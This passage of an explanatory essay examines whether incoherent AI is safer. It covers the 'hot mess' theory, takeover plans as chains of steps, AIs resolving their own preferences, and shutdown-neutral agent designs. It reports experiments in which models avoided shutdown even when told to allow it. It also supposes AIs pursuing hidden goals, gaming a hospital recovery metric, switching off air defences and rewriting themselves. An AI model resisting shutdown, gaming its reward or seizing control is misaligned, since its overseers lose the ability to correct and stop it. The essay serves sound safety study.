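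He also expects incoherence to give people more warning, because an incoherent AI would misbehave at every stage of development, while a coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with people's interests. But if an AI is inconsistent only in rare situations, its developers may get no more warning than they would from a coherent AI with a hidden goal.

Sohl-Dickstein tested whether intelligence and coherence go together by asking scientists he knew. Some listed 60 AI models, animals, people and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by how well a single fixed goal explained each one's behaviour. Within each category, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But the six disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the results suggestive. He adds that people may see less purpose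 in behaviour they don't understand, so a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone just because it does more.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which he co-wrote, repeats the accident forecast based on its measurements of error. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the reactor melts down. One of them agreed, after criticism in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligent AI.

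The forecast also has an exception for AIs that developers mistakenly train towards the wrong goal. For example, a hospital's AI rewarded for the share of patients who recover could raise that share by turning away the sickest, and a more capable AI would do this more reliably. Hägele and colleagues worry that as AI becomes more capable, its other errors will shrink towards zero and errors from wrong goals will dominate.

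Low coherence may also be a poor guide to how dangerous an AI is. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on the world. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A new AI with ten times the capability of an old one would then be five times as effective, even if it applied only 30% of its capability coherently and the old one applied 60%. Similarly, Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more.

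### Can an inconsistent AI carry out a long plan?

The best argument that incoherence is protective is that a takeover would take many steps. If an AI has a 99% chance of keeping to its plan at each step, and any slip ruins the plan, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99 to the power 100). The table shows how this chance depends on the AI's consistency and the length of the plan, assuming slips are independent.

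| Consistency at each step | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

An AI that makes mistakes a tenth as often can complete a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The protection that incoherence provides could therefore disappear quickly as AI improves. Developers have a strong reason to reduce these mistakes, since they want AIs that can finish long and difficult tasks.

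Not every slip ruins a plan, either. If the AI with 99% consistency discovers its slips only at the end of a 100-step plan and then starts again, it will need an average of 2.7 attempts, or about 270 steps, to complete the plan. If it checks its work after every ten steps and repeats only the stages that went wrong, it will need an average of about 111 steps. If it catches and corrects nine in ten of its slips immediately, its chance of completing the plan in a single attempt rises from 37% to 90%.

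Checking its own work helps an AI only if it can undo the mistakes it finds, which is often impossible in the real world. An AI that accidentally emailed its takeover plan to its developer could not take the email back. So inconsistency is most protective against plans that depend on secrecy, because one slip can reveal them.

Incoherence offers almost no protection against a single decisive act. An AI that runs a country's air defences could switch them off in one step, and 99% consistency is more than enough for that. Getting control of them may have taken hundreds of steps, but the AI need not have planned any of those steps if the government gave it control to save money.

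### What happens to an incoherent AI's good intentions?

The same arithmetic applies to commitments that people want an AI to keep. Suppose an AI has a rule never to move a client's money without permission, and follows it 99% of the time when breaking it would be convenient. After 100 such occasions, there is a 63% chance that it has broken the rule at least once.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment that gives an idea of how much a model's compliance can vary. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and continued with the problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of avoiding shutdown fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only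 to 72% for Grok 4.

Thorstad finds these results less alarming than they sound. The models were only trying to finish a harmless task, and in a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models tested. These models are also old now. But a 2% failure rate can matter when developers rely on shutdown repeatedly, because an AI that resisted 2% of requests would have an 87% chance of resisting at least one in a hundred.

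Accidents have one advantage over the pursuit of a wrong goal, in that they are less likely to happen all at once. Suppose 100 copies of an AI each run one town's electricity supply, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a storm. On average, one town loses power and the others can send help. If the copies shared a goal that a blackout would serve, they could cut off every town on the same day. However, copies with the same training may make the same mistake in an unfamiliar storm, even if a blackout serves none of their goals.

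This advantage also disappears when a single failure can cause a disaster. If a government's AI adviser recommends an attack because of a quirk in a report's wording, and the government follows the advice, the war does as much harm as if the AI had wanted it.

### Would an AI settle its conflicts beforehand?

An AI might resolve its incoherence before a decisive moment. If it foresees a large decision in which its preferences will conflict, it has a reason to settle the conflict first. Yudkowsky argues in his Arbital article that this limits how long an inconsistency can last. Even if training doesn't remove it, the AI will do so when improving itself, unless it misses or tolerates the inconsistency.

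An AI that makes its preferences consistent might do so in a way its makers dislike. If it had circular preferences among obeying its developer, obeying the law and curing a disease, it could resolve them by putting its developer first, but it could also decide that curing the disease matters more than obeying anyone. If it did this after its last safety test, it would make the high-stakes decision using a ranking nobody had examined.

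Some designs would make such a change especially likely. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley suggested that an AI could deal with moral uncertainty by giving each decision to a randomly chosen subagent, with each subagent following a different moral theory. But a subagent could use its turn to rewrite the whole AI in its own favour. If only one of three subagents would do this, it would have a 98% chance of being chosen for at least one of the first ten opportunities. The subagents could also agree to merge into a single agent with a compromise goal, which the developers might find equally unwelcome.

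Bales is less sure that AIs would repair themselves, though people often argue that they could do so easily because they are made of code. By his argument about successors, an agent with circular preferences might see any particular repair as a loss. An AI also cannot settle a conflict over a decision it has not imagined, unless it finds a general rule that happens to cover that decision.

Sohl-Dickstein accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, perhaps as people do when they form an organisation with a mission. He suggests watching whether AIs start becoming more coherent as they become more intelligent, which he would take as a warning that the more frightening kind of failure is possible. But developers would have to measure coherence in unusual situations too, or they might mistake growing consistency in everyday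 tasks for a general increase in coherence.

### How should people predict an AI's behaviour?

If AIs repair their own incoherence before large decisions, people can reasonably model them as maximising expected utility even in situations without precedent. But people learn very little from this alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales argues that they also need to know something about what the AI values.

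You could get some of this knowledge by studying current systems, or by assuming that an AI's goals are fairly simple. For example, if an AI values winning chess games, with no limit on where, when or how many, you can predict that it will try to survive and acquire resources, since both would help it win more games. If it values winning only the present game, the prediction is much weaker. The prediction depends heavily on the assumption about goals, which Bales suggests may matter more than whether the mathematical model fits exactly.

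If AIs stay incoherent, modeling an AI as having one utility function could mislead people about how it will act in decisive situations. Suppose that in an unprecedented crash, 70% of an AI's copies would hold their shares and 30% would sell. Such a model could correctly predict that most copies will hold, but if 1,000 copies manage money, about 300 will sell, perhaps enough to make the crash worse. Estimating how often each response occurs, as engineers do with machine failures, would be more useful here, although nobody can measure these rates for a crisis that has never happened.

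Bales therefore recommends using several kinds of model together. Yudkowsky doubts that people could predict an advanced AI's specific inconsistencies, but he says a plan for safe development should not depend on the AI becoming coherent unless there are further safeguards in case it does not.

### Could developers keep an AI incoherent for safety?

Yudkowsky thinks developers might be able to build a powerful but incoherent AI if that turned out to be safer, though it would be difficult. They would have to ensure that neither their training nor the AI itself removed the incoherence. One way might be to run known algorithms with enormous computing power while preventing the AI from changing itself or creating other agents. This would also mean giving up some of the most profitable uses of AI, including the development of better AI.

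Some proposals depend on incomplete preferences, where an agent neither prefers one of two options nor values them equally. For instance, you might be unable to choose between a career in law and one in music, and still be unable to choose if the law firm offered another $100 a year. If you had valued the two careers equally, the extra $100 would have led you to choose law.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training AIs to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is the whole course of events until shutdown. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is.

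Suppose an AI will earn $10 if its owner shuts it down at noon and $20 if it runs until evening. It can spend $1 to reduce the chance of shutdown at noon from 50% to 1%. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would pay, because this raises its expected earnings from $15 to $18.90. Thornley's agent would not, because paying leaves it $1 poorer whether it stops at noon or in the evening. It still prefers to earn more in the time it has, so it could be useful. But if blocking shutdown were free, this reasoning would not favour either blocking shutdown or allowing it.

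*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also relies on incomplete preferences. In its model, the AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences and receives a shutdown instruction along with them.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents on Thornley's idea, in experiments that Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers measured neutrality as

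neutrality = −sum, over all game lengths, of (p × log₂ p),

where p is the chance that the agent brings about a game of that length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in games of each length.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an ordinary agent will choose the long game and collect 100, while a neutral agent will choose each equally often and average 50.5. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two lengths it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects. In the case of shutdown, some of this loss is intended, because the extra coins tempt an ordinary agent to resist.

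He thinks such measures may be less necessary than people assume. An agent that cares about people would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing is dangerous. If the request raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, it might well decide to stop, and could do so while remaining fully coherent. But this depends on the agent caring about the people making the request and trusting their judgement, and it might trust its own judgement more in a crisis that nobody has seen before.

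Thorstad also expects willingness to shut down to carry over to new situations. He argues that an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The same could be true of neutrality, though a grid of coins is very different from a decision about a war. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more realistic test by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an AI at work and letting the AI check that the request is genuine. But like replays of past conversations, it cannot test an AI in a situation that has never arisen.

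### Would incomplete preferences last?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They imagine choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. They trade one pizza for another only when both agree. So they keep a mushroom pizza when offered anchovy, because John objects, and an anchovy pizza when offered pepperoni, because David objects.

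John and David could both do better by making a deal. John agrees to sometimes swap mushroom for anchovy, and David agrees to sometimes swap anchovy for pepperoni. If the two swaps happen equally often, they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Repeated deals like this would give the pair a single consistent ranking. Similarly, deals between the competing interests inside an AI could remove its neutrality about shutdown.

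Wentworth and Lorell admit that their argument is not fully rigorous. For example, it assumes that the two bargaining parties have the same expectations about future offers, and bargaining can break down.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that an agent doesn't need such deals if it compares whole plans, because it can already choose a plan with the same result as any deal that would make it better off. The paper gives a rule under which the agent chooses any acceptable plan that is not worse than another available plan, and proves that this avoids both accepting sure losses and missing sure gains.

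The agent may still behave as if it had a complete ranking once it has chosen. The paper's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, you can predict where it will go, but its choice was still arbitrary. The same behavior could be dangerous in an AI that arbitrarily chose a plan in which it keeps running, and then resisted anyone who tried to interrupt the plan. Thornley's agent would not resist if it had to give something up to do so, as in the example with the $1 payment.

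The remaining difficulty is options that the agent did not foresee. The paper proves that such options can make an agent behave as if some gaps in its preferences had closed, but that some gaps always remain. Its proofs for this case leave out chance events, which any real crisis would involve. They also do not guarantee that neutrality about shutdown will be among the gaps that remain.
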